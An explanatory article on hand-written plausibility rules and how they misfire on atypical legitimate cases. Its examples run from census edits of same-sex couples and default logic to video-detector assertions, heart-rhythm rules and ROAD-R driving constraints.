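# Commonsense plausibility rules that misfire on unusual but legitimate cases

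## What plausibility rules are and how they go wrong

Software that handles many people, images or records usually contains some hand-written checks on what a normal case looks like. A check might require that a patient's weight fall within a certain range, or that a car in one frame of a video still be there in the next. These checks catch real mistakes, but they also flag people and events that are merely unusual.

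BBC's *Airline keeps mistaking 101-year-old woman for baby* reports that American Airlines' booking system apparently cannot handle a birth year of 1922, so it treats a passenger named Patricia as a baby born in 2022. She and the cabin crew laughed off the latest mix-up, but on an earlier occasion airport staff had no transport ready for her in the terminal because they were expecting a baby. A program that keeps only the last two digits of a birth year and picks the most recent year that fits would make this mistake, though it would be right for every passenger under 100.

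A plausibility rule is a human-written check that specifies what a normal input, output or record must look like. The rule fires when a case breaks that condition. Some of these cases are errors. Others are atypical legitimate cases, which are real and correctly recorded or permitted. When the rule fires on one of these, it raises a false flag.

The code around the rule determines what happens next. The system may flag the case for a human to look at, correct it automatically by replacing the unusual value with one that fits the rule, or suppress it by deleting, hiding, ignoring or refusing it. Designers also choose between a hard rule, which allows no breach, and a soft rule, which only lowers a score or triggers a review.

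The United States census shows how much it matters what a plausibility rule does with the answers it flags. When a 1990 form listed two people of the same sex as spouses, the Census Bureau treated the answers as a logical contradiction. In most such cases it changed the sex of one partner, so the pair counted as a different-sex married couple. *Census Scandal*, a trade-press article by Evans, quotes Bureau official Gregory Spencer as saying "we simply changed the partner's sex". The practice probably led to an undercount of gay and lesbian couples, according to *The Measurement of Same Sex Unmarried Partner Couples in the 2000 US Census*.

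For the 2000 census, the Bureau left both sexes as recorded and changed "husband/wife" to "unmarried partner". This improved the count of couples, but it was still an automatic correction. *Unbinding the Ties*, a study of the edits, concluded that the edits combined groups of couples that differed most in how often children lived with them. The Census Bureau's *The Evolution of Data Collection for Same-Sex Married Couple Households* reports that the Bureau made the same change in the American Community Survey, a large household survey, from 2005 to 2013. New York legalized same-sex marriage in 2011, and Maine, Maryland and Washington followed in 2012. A legally married same-sex couple in New York could therefore answer the 2012 survey correctly and still be counted as unmarried partners.

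Machine-learning models can fail the same people for a different reason. They learn their categories from examples and tend to do badly on anything those examples rarely included. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) put animals on the road in a driving simulator. The object detector, whose training data had contained no such animals, detected none of them. Nobody had written a rule that roads are free of animals, so there was no rule to correct, and the usual remedy is more data and more training. The Census Bureau's assumption about spouses, by contrast, was a written instruction that people could read, dispute and change.

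Written rules can still be hard to find. In *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), the computer scientist Raymond Reiter pointed out that many language-understanding programs had assumptions built into their reasoning code rather than listed among their stored facts.

### Defaults and their exceptions

Reiter described a pattern of reasoning that takes the form "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume...". In one of his examples, an airline travel program assumes by default that a person's home town is Palo Alto. The program may use this default only after it has tried and failed to deduce another answer, so an empty home-town field is not enough. If the program also holds the fact that people live in the city where their employer is, and it can work out the employer's city, it must use that city instead.

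In his better-known example, the statements "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" contradict one another in ordinary logic as soon as there is a penguin. Writing the exceptions into the rule (all birds fly except penguins, ostriches, and so on) removes the contradiction. But a program told only that Tweety is a bird can then no longer conclude that Tweety flies, because it would first have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin, an ostrich, or anything else on the list. A default with exceptions lets the program conclude that Tweety flies unless it can show that Tweety is one of the exceptions.

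Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, which became a journal article in 1980, turned this into a formal system. A default there has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion:

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

Under one plausibility rule, if x is a bird and nothing known rules out that x flies, we conclude that x flies. Reiter regarded such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. In standard logic, new premises never take away an old conclusion, but here, learning that a bird named Tweety is a penguin takes away the conclusion that Tweety flies. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes its use throughout everyday life, medical diagnosis and science.

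The list of exceptions to a plausibility rule can't be completed, a difficulty that John McCarthy named the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy imagined a man who, when given a river-crossing puzzle, proposes walking to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter. Shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. In *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), a draft on the bird example, McCarthy added that nobody has ever heard of some exceptions, so they can hardly be part of anyone's common sense.

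McCarthy's remedy was to leave a labelled gap in the rule. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, used a predicate "ab", for "abnormal". In slightly simplified notation:

bird(x) and not ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x)

ostrich(x) → ab(aspect2(x))

A bird flies unless it is abnormal in a way that matters for flying, as ostriches are. The reasoning procedure, circumscription, treats as few things as abnormal as the known facts allow. When someone discovers a new kind of flightless bird, adding one line stops the program from concluding that it flies, without changing the original rule.

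The "aspects" let a rule treat an object as abnormal in one respect and normal in others. McCarthy noted that every object is abnormal in some way, and an ostrich that cannot fly should still count as having feathers. The 1990 census edit broke this principle. The combination of the couples' answers was unusual, and the Bureau resolved it by changing the entry for one person's sex, which may have been ordinary and accurate.

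McCarthy also saw that a default can be a convention about who has to speak up, and need not rest on frequencies. A customer who orders a bird cage need not mention that the bird flies, and can refuse to pay for a cage without a top, but a customer with a penguin has to say so. The convention does no harm even if most of the birds are penguins, as long as their owners can say so, which they can't do on a form with no place for the exception.

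McCarthy's 1982 draft ends with problems for future work. The rules to formalize include "teachers are female" and "policemen are male", followed by the facts that Jane is a policeman and that Evelyn is often a man's name in England. McCarthy was looking for a logic in which the fact about Jane would cancel the default that policemen are male. A data-entry check with the same default and no way to cancel it would report Jane's record as a mistake.

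*Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (Reiter and Criscuolo, 1980) showed that defaults that look sensible one at a time can also conflict. In an example of Reiter's that McCarthy's draft repeats, one default is that a man lives in the same city as his wife, and another is that he lives in the same city as his employer. Pat's wife is in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. If a programmer runs both defaults as hard checks, at least one will reject any city Pat gives.

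### How a default becomes a hard rule

Deleting one condition can make a plausibility rule misfire. Kimbrell and colleagues built a program that monitors surrounding traffic for signs of obstacles that the object detector has missed. If a group of cars changes lanes in the same place, something is probably blocking the road. The rule has exceptions, including one named "abnormal_obstacle" and another for intersections, where cars change lanes for ordinary reasons. In the code, each exception is a condition that succeeds when the program fails to prove something, the mechanism Reiter described in 1978. Without the second exception, the program would infer a hidden obstacle from ordinary lane changes at an intersection.

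Losing the exception has a further effect when the rule is used to check records. A default applies only when information is missing, so "birds fly" is dropped once the program has information that a particular bird cannot fly. A hard check built from the same sentence runs on records where that information has already been entered, and the entry "cannot fly" triggers the check. Evidence that should have cancelled the assumption now counts as evidence of an error. The couples of 1990 had given such evidence on an official form, and the Bureau edited it out.

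The Bureau did have reason to be suspicious. Reiter's and McCarthy's logics start from facts taken as true, but a census office cannot assume that the answers on its forms are correct. Because different-sex couples far outnumber same-sex couples, even a low rate of wrongly ticked boxes produces many false records of same-sex couples. This is a good reason to recheck the forms but a much weaker reason to overwrite them, since the rule alone cannot distinguish a mistake from an accurate answer.

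Overwriting also makes the mistake hard to undo. Reiter described a travel consultant who assumes a client starts from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip, and then learns the client starts from Los Angeles. To repair the plan, the consultant has to know which parts depended on the assumption. Reiter suggested storing each conclusion with the defaults that support it. If an automatic correction isn't marked in the record, this information is lost.

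Lists of permitted values raise a related problem. They rest on what Reiter called the closed world assumption, that whatever the database does not contain is false. This works for an airline timetable because the airline knows all its own flights, so if the timetable shows no direct flight from Vancouver to Moscow, there is none. Reiter stressed that the assumption presumes perfect knowledge of the domain, but people who write drop-down menus of human characteristics seldom have it.

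### A worked example

Suppose a plausibility rule runs over a file of 100,000 records. The numbers are invented, but rare groups often face similar proportions.

| Kind of record | Records | Share on which the rule fires | Firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Atypical but genuine | 300 | 80% | 240 |
| Ordinary | 99,500 | 0% | 0 |

The rule fires 420 times, and 180 of those firings point to real errors, so its precision (the share of firings that are correct) is 180/420, or 43%. The false-flag rate is the share of legitimate cases on which the rule fires. It is only 240/99,800, or 0.24%, across all genuine records, but 80% within the atypical group.

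Both figures are correct. The first is small because 99,500 ordinary records, which were never at risk, sit in the denominator.

The effect of the 420 firings depends on what the system does with the records. If it only flags them, a clerk checks all 420, repairs 180 and passes 240, which takes the clerk's time and may delay the 240 people. If the system corrects them automatically, it repairs at most 180 errors and spoils 240 good records. With the 20 errors that the rule missed, the file then contains at least 260 wrong records, up from 200 before cleaning. If the system deletes them, the atypical group shrinks from 300 records to 60, and anyone who later studies the file may well conclude that such cases hardly ever occur and that the rule was sound.

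Precision alone would not reveal the problem. If the number of errors rose from 200 to 2,000, with fewer ordinary records and everything else unchanged, the rule would make 1,800 true flags and the same 240 false ones, and its precision would climb to 88%. It would still flag 80% of the 300 people in the atypical group. Whether that is acceptable depends on how badly a flag affects the person who receives it, which neither percentage measures.

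### The case for written rules

Plausibility rules are still useful despite these problems. In the example, one simple check finds 90% of the errors in a file too long for any office to read by hand. A programmer can write such a rule in an afternoon, without training data, and a doctor or lawyer who has never trained a model can read it and object. McCarthy defended defaults on similar grounds, arguing that they remain usable when the probabilities are unknown or inconvenient to use. Kimbrell and colleagues add that engineers can adjust the layer of rules without changing the underlying model.

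Rules can also catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. The model's confidence score is little help in finding these errors, because they have high scores by definition. A rule that compares the output with an outside condition, such as the movement of other cars, doesn't need the score.

The simulator experiment with animals gives some indirect support for this. To save computation, Kimbrell and colleagues ran the rules only on frames where the model's estimated uncertainty passed a threshold. The combined system recognized 29% of the animal cases in one simulated town and 33% in another, where the detector alone had recognized none. It missed others because the uncertainty estimate did not always trigger the rules when an animal was present, and a rule that ran on every frame might have caught some of those.

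Engineers who apply such checks to a model's output call them model assertions. Some of the simplest limit how objects in a video may behave from one frame to the next.

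## Rules that expect objects not to flicker or overlap

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, proposed that engineers write short functions that check a model's inputs and outputs and return a score for how serious an error looks, with zero meaning that the function found nothing. The Stanford group had noticed that an object detector trained on still photographs kept losing cars for a frame and finding them again when it was run on video. Such mistakes recur often enough for code to catch them, and each of the group's rules took at most 60 lines. In the video test, the rules caught errors that the model had made with confidence as high as the 94th percentile of all its detections.

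### An identifier, attributes and a time limit

Several of the rules come from one template. The engineer supplies Id, a function that gives each output an identifier, such as a newsreader's name or a tracking number for a car, and Attrs, a function that lists the properties that should stay the same wherever that identifier turns up. T is the shortest time, in seconds, that an object may be present or absent. The group's software, a Python library named OMG, turns these into checks. By default it allows one change between present and absent in any window of T seconds. A car may drive into view, but it breaks the rule if it appears, disappears and reappears within the window.

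The group tested six rules. For each one they drew 50 firings at random and looked for a mistake in the model's output.

| Rule | When it fires | Firings with a model error, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object vanishes and returns too quickly | 48 |
| Appear | An object is present too briefly | 44 |
| Multibox | Three boxes overlap heavily | 50 |
| Agree | Camera and lidar (laser ranging) detections do not match | 49 |
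| News | A face in one TV scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 50 |
| ECG | A heart-rhythm class changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 50 |

### Correction by majority

When an attribute varies, OMG proposes the most common value. If a detector labels an object "car" in nine frames and "truck" in one, OMG proposes changing "truck" to "car". When an object breaks the time limit, OMG can remove, modify or add detections. To add one, it needs another function written by the engineer, such as one that averages the object's positions in nearby frames.

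Kang and colleagues used these corrections as training labels without having a human check them. They trained a detector on 1,000 frames of night-time street video, 750 of which had set off the flicker rule. Its score on another day's footage rose from 34.4 to 49.9 mAP (mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is lower when the detector misses objects or draws false or badly placed boxes). In a driving test, where lidar detections filled in for the camera's, the score rose from 10.6 to 14.1. The heart-rhythm classifier improved less, from 70.7% to 72.1% accuracy.

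The video gain is large for labels that need no human annotation, but the majority label can be wrong. Suppose a gender classifier misreads a newsreader on eight of ten frames in a scene. The news rule fires, and the precision check counts this as a success because the model did make errors. The correction then changes the two right answers to match the eight wrong ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition in vehicles, warns of this problem with its own measure of label flicker, since a system that always gives the same wrong label scores 100% for consistency.

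The group also tried using the rules only to choose which frames people should label. On the street video, this reached a target of 62 mAP with 40% fewer labels than choosing frames at random or by the model's uncertainty. A false flag here uses up one label, and the labeller can confirm the unusual case, giving the model a correct example. The selection method assumes that fewer firings mean a better model and favours rules whose firings are falling, but a real, rare event keeps triggering the rule however good the detector becomes.

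### What fifty firings can show

In the table, when "flicker" and "appear" fired without a model error, the detector was right but the identifier, which does the tracking, had mixed up its objects. If these mistakes also count as errors, both rules score 50 out of 50. Counting them is reasonable for a rule meant to catch any fault in the system, but an automatic correction may still overwrite a correct detection in these cases.

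Finding no false flags in a sample of 50 firings is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a false-flag rate of about 5.8%. If a share p of all firings are false flags, the chance of drawing 50 with none is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. With p at 5.8%, a system with 10,000 firings a day could produce about 580 false flags a day.

A larger sample would narrow that range but still not give any group's false-flag rate, because a sample of firings leaves out the legitimate cases on which the rule did not fire. A sample of 50 firings also has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of missing a group that accounts for 1% of firings, even if the rule fires on every member of that group.

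The video and driving tests included only vehicles, so the precision figures for flicker, appear, multibox and agree do not cover pedestrians.

Precision also does not show how many errors a rule misses. Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 street frames from a commercial service and found that 32 of the 469 boxes had the wrong class. A rule that an object must keep its class from frame to frame caught four of these errors.

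Catching most errors usually means accepting many more false alarms. *TRIM* (2026) measures this trade-off for a learned monitor that tracks the internal activity of a 3D object detector over several frames. The best version raised a false alarm on 23.9% of error-free cases when set to catch half of the detector's errors, and on 75.9% when set to catch 95%. A hand-written rule may do better or worse, but nobody can tell from its precision alone.

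### A pillar and three people

The next two cases are illustrations with invented numbers.

Suppose a camera records ten frames a second and the flicker rule uses a window T of one second. A pedestrian walks behind a pillar and is hidden for 0.6 seconds, so the detector correctly draws no box for six frames. Her box has disappeared and reappeared within a second, so the rule fires, and the correction adds six boxes roughly where she is. These boxes help a car that must keep track of her, but they are wrong as training labels for a detector of visible people, because they mark the pillar as a pedestrian.

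A person walking behind a row of pillars may be visible for only 0.6 seconds at a time. If the tracker loses her at each pillar and gives her a new number when she returns, each glimpse counts as a separate object that was present too briefly. This triggers the appear rule, which may remove the correct detection from the output.

In real footage, objects can overlap or disappear from view. *Measurement-wise Occlusion in Multi-object Tracking* (2018) describes a benchmark video in which other people and street lights hide pedestrians, and the tracker has no record of the street lights. The benchmark's standard scoring code also leaves out many people who are heavily hidden or standing still, so losing them may lower a tracker's score only slightly.

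Some newer systems limit the guesswork. *Albireo* (2026), a design for running video detection on small devices, treats flicker as a brief miss of an object that is still visible, and lists partial occlusion among the causes. It retains a confirmed object through at most two missed detections in a row. If the detector ran on every frame, the pedestrian behind the pillar would stay hidden for longer than that. *iSEE* (2026) instead trains a model to keep hidden objects in memory. Its score for locating them fell by less than three points between the shortest and the longest occlusions, while that of a rival model, Loci-Looped, fell by almost half.

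In the second illustration, three people of equal height stand one behind another, each 60 pixels wide in the image and 15 pixels further to the right than the one before. Their bounding boxes all share a strip 30 pixels wide and together cover a width of 90 pixels. The usual measure of overlap, shared area divided by total area, is one third. A multibox rule fires on them if its threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5.

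In *CrowdHuman*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2018) counted such triples in 15,000 photographs they had picked for being crowded. They found an average of 0.51 per image with an overlap above 0.3 (about 7,650 in all) and 0.03 per image with an overlap above 0.5 (about 450). Kang and colleagues had trained their video detector on COCO, whose pictures of people averaged only 0.02 triples per image even with an overlap above 0.1. An engineer who looked there for exceptions to the multibox rule would have found hardly any.

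Most detectors already contain an older rule of this kind. Non-maximum suppression deletes a box that heavily overlaps a stronger one, on the assumption that both mark the same object. As Shao and colleagues explain, in a crowd it can delete people whom the detector had correctly told apart. A stricter overlap limit loses more people, and a looser one lets more duplicates through. (Benchmarks of partly hidden pedestrians measure the losses, and a later section takes them up.)

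### Soft rules and written exceptions

Kang and colleagues concede part of this in an appendix, where they class the rule about three overlapping vehicles as an "unlikely scenario" and write that such rules "may not be 100% precise" and will be "soft assertions". But they class "cars should not flicker" as a physical constraint, in the same category as a rule that atoms should not overlap. The flicker rule should be soft too, because a car that is still there can vanish from a detector's output when a passing lorry blocks the camera's view of it for half a second.

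The agree rule has a similar gap. In the group's example code, it counts every lidar box that no camera box overlaps, and the group reasoned that if the rule fires, at least one sensor must be wrong. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) describes a system that makes an exception for objects a sensor could not have seen. The system combines several roadside sensors and assigns each object degrees of belief that it exists, that it does not, and that its existence cannot be determined. When one sensor fails to report an object that another has seen, the system first checks whether the object was out of range or hidden from that sensor. If so, it ignores the missing report. But it uses the other objects it is tracking to work out what is hidden, so it would not make the exception for an object behind a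 pillar that it isn't tracking.

Most of their other checks are graded. One multiplies the belief in an object by e^(−D/3.5), where D is its distance in metres from the nearest stretch of road on a digital map. For a pedestrian 3.5 metres from the road, 37% of the belief remains and the rest shifts to "does not exist". Another check treats an object under two metres in both length and width as implausible if it moves faster than 20 metres a second (72 km/h), and shifts all belief in it to "unknown". A small motorcycle on a highway could trigger this check.

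Geissler and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion can make an object look smaller than it is and so trigger the size-and-speed check. They expect the effect to be brief and to affect all sensors equally. This is a fair answer for their purpose, which is to find a faulty sensor from averages over many objects, though they tested the method only in simulation. But if a car relies on the same score to decide whether anyone is there, it could miss a half-hidden motorcyclist.

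Similar rules are now used to grade AI-generated videos. *World Consistency Score* (2025) lowers a video's score for flicker and for objects that enter or leave without explanation. *FVScore* (2026) gives an AI judge written instructions to look for melting shapes, extra limbs and missing parts. The instructions exempt changes of pose and expression, normal motion, gradual lighting changes, and objects that move in or out of the frame. They also have the judge compare each object with its first appearance, so a person who has one arm throughout should pass. But they describe the judge's job as to "FIND DEFECTS, not to confirm everything is fine", which may well encourage false flags.

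### Thirty seconds of heart rhythm

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of it on a portable recorder for a diagnosis. Kang and colleagues turned this into a rule that a classifier's output should not switch from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds. The rule looks better founded than the others because it came from medical experts, but the 30-second minimum is a threshold for diagnosis and doesn't rule out a six-second episode.

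In *Irregular atrial arrhythmias shorter than 30 s*, van Vreeswijk, Rama and colleagues (2026) studied 23,451 American patients who wore heart monitors. Technicians checked each episode that the software found. In the first two days, 219 patients had irregular episodes that were too short to count, with a median length of 6.6 seconds. Later in the monitoring, 45.7% of these patients had episodes of 30 seconds or more, compared with 5.2% of the others.

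Fredriksson, Kemp Gudmundsdottir and colleagues (2020), in *Brief episodes of rapid irregular atrial activity (micro-AF) are a risk marker*, found the same pattern in Swedes aged 75 and 76. The short episodes averaged six beats. Two more weeks of monitoring detected atrial fibrillation in 13% of the people with short episodes and 3% of a comparison group. They note that the 30-second limit rests on consensus. Few episodes fell close to that limit, as most lasted either less than ten seconds or long enough to qualify as atrial fibrillation. Shortening T to 20 seconds would therefore spare very few of the short episodes.

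The rule may also affect some groups of patients more than others. Among 714 patients with a stroke or a brief stroke-like attack, *Short-duration atrial fibrillation in ischemic stroke* (Boettger, Macius and colleagues, 2025) found short episodes of atrial fibrillation in 37.0% of women and 22.8% of men, and more often in older patients. These figures need some caution because they come from a single centre and the paper gives two totals for patients with short episodes, 207 and 221.

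It is less clear whether short episodes do harm. *Challenging anticoagulation decisions in atrial fibrillation*, a review, cites a registry of 5,379 patients in which episodes shorter than 15 to 20 seconds did not raise the risk of stroke over two years. A doctor may have good reason not to treat these episodes, but can only consider them if the software has left them in the record.

The case is stronger for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers. Doctors call a run of it "non-sustained" if it lasts less than 30 seconds, as *Ventricular tachycardia risk prediction with an abbreviated duration mobile cardiac telemetry* explains. The 30-second rule, if reused for a classifier that names this rhythm, would fire on every non-sustained run that interrupts a normal heartbeat. *Risk Stratification of Sudden Cardiac Death After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Bui and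 Waks, 2018) reviews a trial in which patients with runs of four to seven beats after a heart attack had 2.3 times the hazard of sudden death. Runs of three beats showed no such link, and another trial linked short runs to cardiovascular death in general but not to sudden death. *Non-Echocardiographic Evaluation of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* lists non-sustained runs as an independent risk factor for sudden death in people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

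The test data probably helped the rule score 50 out of 50. *RT-AFNet* describes 8,528 recordings of 9 to 60 seconds, each with one label for the whole recording, and *A meta-learning method with reduced data requirements* gives their median length as 30 seconds. Anyone who checks against those labels will count a brief change of rhythm as a mistake, even if it was real. The gain in accuracy after training has the same weakness, because it may partly come from the model learning to give one answer per recording.

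### Learning the rule from data

If hand-set limits are the trouble, they can be learned from data instead. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called Fixy that does this. An engineer chooses quantities, such as a detected object's volume and speed. Fixy learns from existing labels how common each value is, scores new values accordingly, and gives an object's track the average logarithm of its scores. In the paper's example, a truck scores 0.37 and 0.39 for its volume on two frames and 0.21 for its speed, so the track gets (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 = −1.17.

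Fixy then ranks the tracks for human auditors. It puts the most probable unlabelled tracks first when the goal is to find objects that labellers missed, and the least probable tracks first when the goal is to find a model's false detections.

On a public driving data set from Lyft, 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were objects that labellers had really missed. For a hand-written consistency rule, the share was 32% when its flags were put in random order and 39% when the model's most confident detections came first. On the team's own data, Fixy reached 76%, compared with 49% for the rule in random order and 71% in confidence order. The advertised doubling of precision therefore holds against random order on the Lyft data, but on the team's own data Fixy beats confidence ordering by only five points.

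Fixy found a motorcycle close to the car that both the labellers and an internal audit had missed. It was visible for less than a second because traffic hid it. An appear rule with T set to one second would have flagged it, but Fixy also scored its size and speed and ranked it as probably real. Learned scores can evidently prevent a real object from being rejected when it is unusual in only one respect.

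Fixy did keep one hand-written rule, which drops any track with two or fewer observations. The nuScenes data set, from the 2020 driving test, has two frames a second, so an object visible for less than a second gives at most two observations, and the rule would remove it.

The reversed ranking has a different problem, because it treats rarity as a sign of error. A person on a mobility scooter takes up an unusual volume for a pedestrian and moves at an unusual speed, so they may rank near the top of the list of suspected mistakes. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, tested how this affects groups. They simulated two groups of equal size with the same share of true outliers, then altered one, for instance by removing members or making its measurements more variable. All four outlier detectors they tried, including one designed to be fair, treated the groups unfairly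 under at least some of the changes. This can happen even when the data are sound, since some groups are naturally small or varied.

In the real face images examined in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024), many of the outliers were African Americans, who made up less than 15% of the collection. The paper's explanation is that the model used its limited capacity for features that more of the faces shared.

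Neither study tested Fixy, whose auditors can clear a false flag before it does any damage. But scoring by rarity mostly moves the problem from the programmer's assumptions to what the data contains. It also makes the assumption harder to challenge, because no line of code marks a mobility scooter as improbable. Kang and colleagues let engineers learn separate distributions for separate classes, so a team could add one for mobility scooters. Somebody has to think of them first, though, which is the difficulty McCarthy found with lists of exceptions.

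## Logical rules that rewrite a driving system's output

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 rules about what a driving system may report and used them to change the output of six video models. They published the full list with a plain-English explanation of each rule, so readers can see the assumptions, which learned scores leave hidden in data.

The videos came from *ROAD*, for which Singh, Akrigg and colleagues (2021) selected 22 recordings, 170 minutes in all, made by a camera car in the streets of Oxford. Annotators drew about 560,000 boxes around road users and traffic lights. They labelled each box with an agent (such as "cyclist"), its actions ("moving away") and, except for traffic lights, its location ("left pavement"). ROAD-R uses 41 of these labels.

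Of the 243 rules, 214 rule out pairs of labels, such as car and cyclist. Two require every box to have an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. The remaining 27 tie actions to the agents that can perform them, as in "if an agent is crossing it is either a pedestrian or a cyclist". The 41 labels can be switched on or off in 2^41 (about 2.2 trillion) ways, and the rules allow 4,985,868 of them, or about one in 441,000.

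### Three steps

The team wrote a list of rules by hand and removed any that followed from the others. They then checked the rest against the labels of the entire dataset and kept only the rules that every box satisfied.

The last step is a safeguard, because a single recorded exception removes a rule. The team also left out rules that people should follow but break in practice, such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings". To include such rules, they would have needed a richer logic that separates what people should do from what they actually do.

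But the check compares rules with labels, and the labels can be wrong. The team had to drop the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, because annotators had mistakenly given some boxes both labels. In a later manifesto, *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) mention vehicles labelled as both incoming and outgoing. They find it odd to train a model on labels known to be wrong and then correct it for reproducing them.

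The opposite failure, keeping a false rule, is harder to notice. This happens when the rule's exceptions never appear in the video or the annotators had no way to record them. The dataset has 4,212 tracks of pedestrians (a track follows one agent through the video) but only 45 of agents with hazard lights on and four of emergency vehicles. If one emergency vehicle in four did something unusual, a sample of four would contain no example of it about 32% of the time (0.75^4).

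### True of the labels, doubtful on the road

Several of the published rules fit the dataset perfectly but have legitimate exceptions on British roads.

| Rule | Meaning of the label | Legitimate exception |
|---|---|---|
| A cyclist cannot brake | The agent is slowing down and its brake lights are lit | A cyclist slows for a junction |
| A pedestrian cannot have the hazard lights on | Hazard lights are flashing on a vehicle | A mobility scooter user on the road switches on the hazard lights |
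| A pedestrian cannot overtake | The agent moves around a slow-moving road user | A walker passes a slower walker |
| A red traffic light cannot be amber | The light of that colour is lit | British signals show red and amber together before green |
| A red traffic light cannot be green | The light of that colour is lit | A green filter arrow shows beside a red light |

Whether a braking cyclist breaks the first rule depends on the annotator. Bicycles rarely have brake lights, so an annotator who looks for them will never label a cyclist as braking, while one who goes by speed will do so often. The dataset contains 738 tracks of cyclists, some of whom must have slowed down. None has the label "braking", since the last step would otherwise have removed the rule. The rule therefore reflects how the annotators used the word "braking". Two longer rules in the same list include cyclists among the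 agents that can brake, which suggests that the team did not rule this out from the start. The "cyclist" label also covers electric bicycles, some of which do have brake lights.

The hazard-light rule can misfire on mobility scooters, depending on how an annotator labels them. In Britain, the faster class of mobility scooter may use the road at up to 8 miles an hour, and the law requires it to have indicators that can also work as hazard lights. ROAD-R has no label for such a vehicle. Singh and colleagues had planned a "small vehicle" class but found no examples in their videos, and ROAD-R leaves the class out. The "motorbike" label includes scooters with two or three wheels, so an annotator might use it for a three-wheeled mobility scooter, and the rules let motorbikes use hazard lights. A four-wheeled one has no obvious label. If the annotator chooses "pedestrian", which the label list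 defines as "a person including children", the rules treat the scooter's hazard lights as impossible.

Overtaking is similar. On busy Oxford pavements people surely walked round one another, but the annotators evidently kept the word for traffic.

The two rules about traffic lights misfire in a case that hardly depends on an annotator's judgement. Oxford's signals show red and amber together for about two seconds (24 frames at the dataset's 12 frames a second) every time they change from red to green. Both colours apply under the label definitions, but Singh and colleagues allowed only one action label for a traffic light at any moment. The annotators therefore had to choose, and no exception turned up in the last step. A system that correctly reports both colours breaks the rule, and the accuracy score counts one of the two as a mistake.

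That case need not cause much harm, since red and amber both mean stop. The filter arrow matters more, because it lets drivers go in one direction while the main light stays red. Giunchiglia and colleagues' main example of an impossible prediction is a light that is red and green at once.

The rules are also specific to a place. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) applies the same style of labelling to footage from Waymo, the American driverless-car company. A team reusing the rules on this footage would have to repeat the last step on the new labels, and might lose some rules and gain others.

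Some rules have no exceptions. In the manifesto's medical example, a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than their risk within five. This is true by definition, so it holds for every patient, however unusual. In a test on British health records, neural networks' predictions broke this rule for more than 99% of patients. A hard rule works well in this case, but much less well for a claim about what cyclists do.

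### Two ways to use a rule

A constrained loss applies the rules during training. A model learns by reducing a number called the loss, which measures its mistakes, and the team added a penalty for broken rules:

L = α Σ (1 − t(r))

Here t(r) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the model's output satisfies rule r, and α sets the weight of the rules. Suppose a model gives a box a score of 0.8 for "cyclist" and 0.6 for "braking". The rule is "not braking or not cyclist", and its two halves are true to degrees 0.4 and 0.2. One of the three formulas the team tried takes the larger value, so the penalty is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Another adds the two values, so the penalty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Under the first formula, the model can reduce the penalty fastest by lowering the score for "braking".

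This method does not guarantee that the trained model will follow the rules, and in the team's tests it did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke them. A constrained output does guarantee that the final labels satisfy the rules. It changes the model's answer afterwards and not the model itself, so a company can add it to a system whose inner workings it cannot see. A solver can change the model's labels but must satisfy all 243 rules, and it looks for the allowed set of labels with the lowest total penalty for changes. This took at most a few thousandths of a second per prediction. The correction is fully automatic, with no human review of the case.

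### Correcting a cyclist

Take a box that the model has labelled "cyclist", "braking", "moving towards" and "in the vehicle's lane". The labels break the rule that a cyclist cannot brake. If every change costs the same, the solver looks for the smallest repair:

- Deleting "braking" leaves a cyclist who is moving towards the car in its lane, which the rules allow.
- Deleting "cyclist" leaves a box with no agent, which breaks another rule. The solver would have to add an agent that can brake, such as a car, and that makes two changes.
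- Adding a label cannot help, because "braking" and "cyclist" would still be there together.

The solver therefore deletes "braking". The car still has the rider's position and direction but no longer has the information that the rider is slowing down. If the model was right, the solver has removed correct information, and the final output doesn't show that anything was deleted.

The same method can also repair a real mistake. Suppose a person is wheeling a bicycle across the road, as the victim of the 2018 Tempe crash was, and the model outputs the labels "cyclist", "pedestrian", "pushing object" and "in the vehicle's lane". Deleting "cyclist" is the only one-label repair, and it is the correct one.

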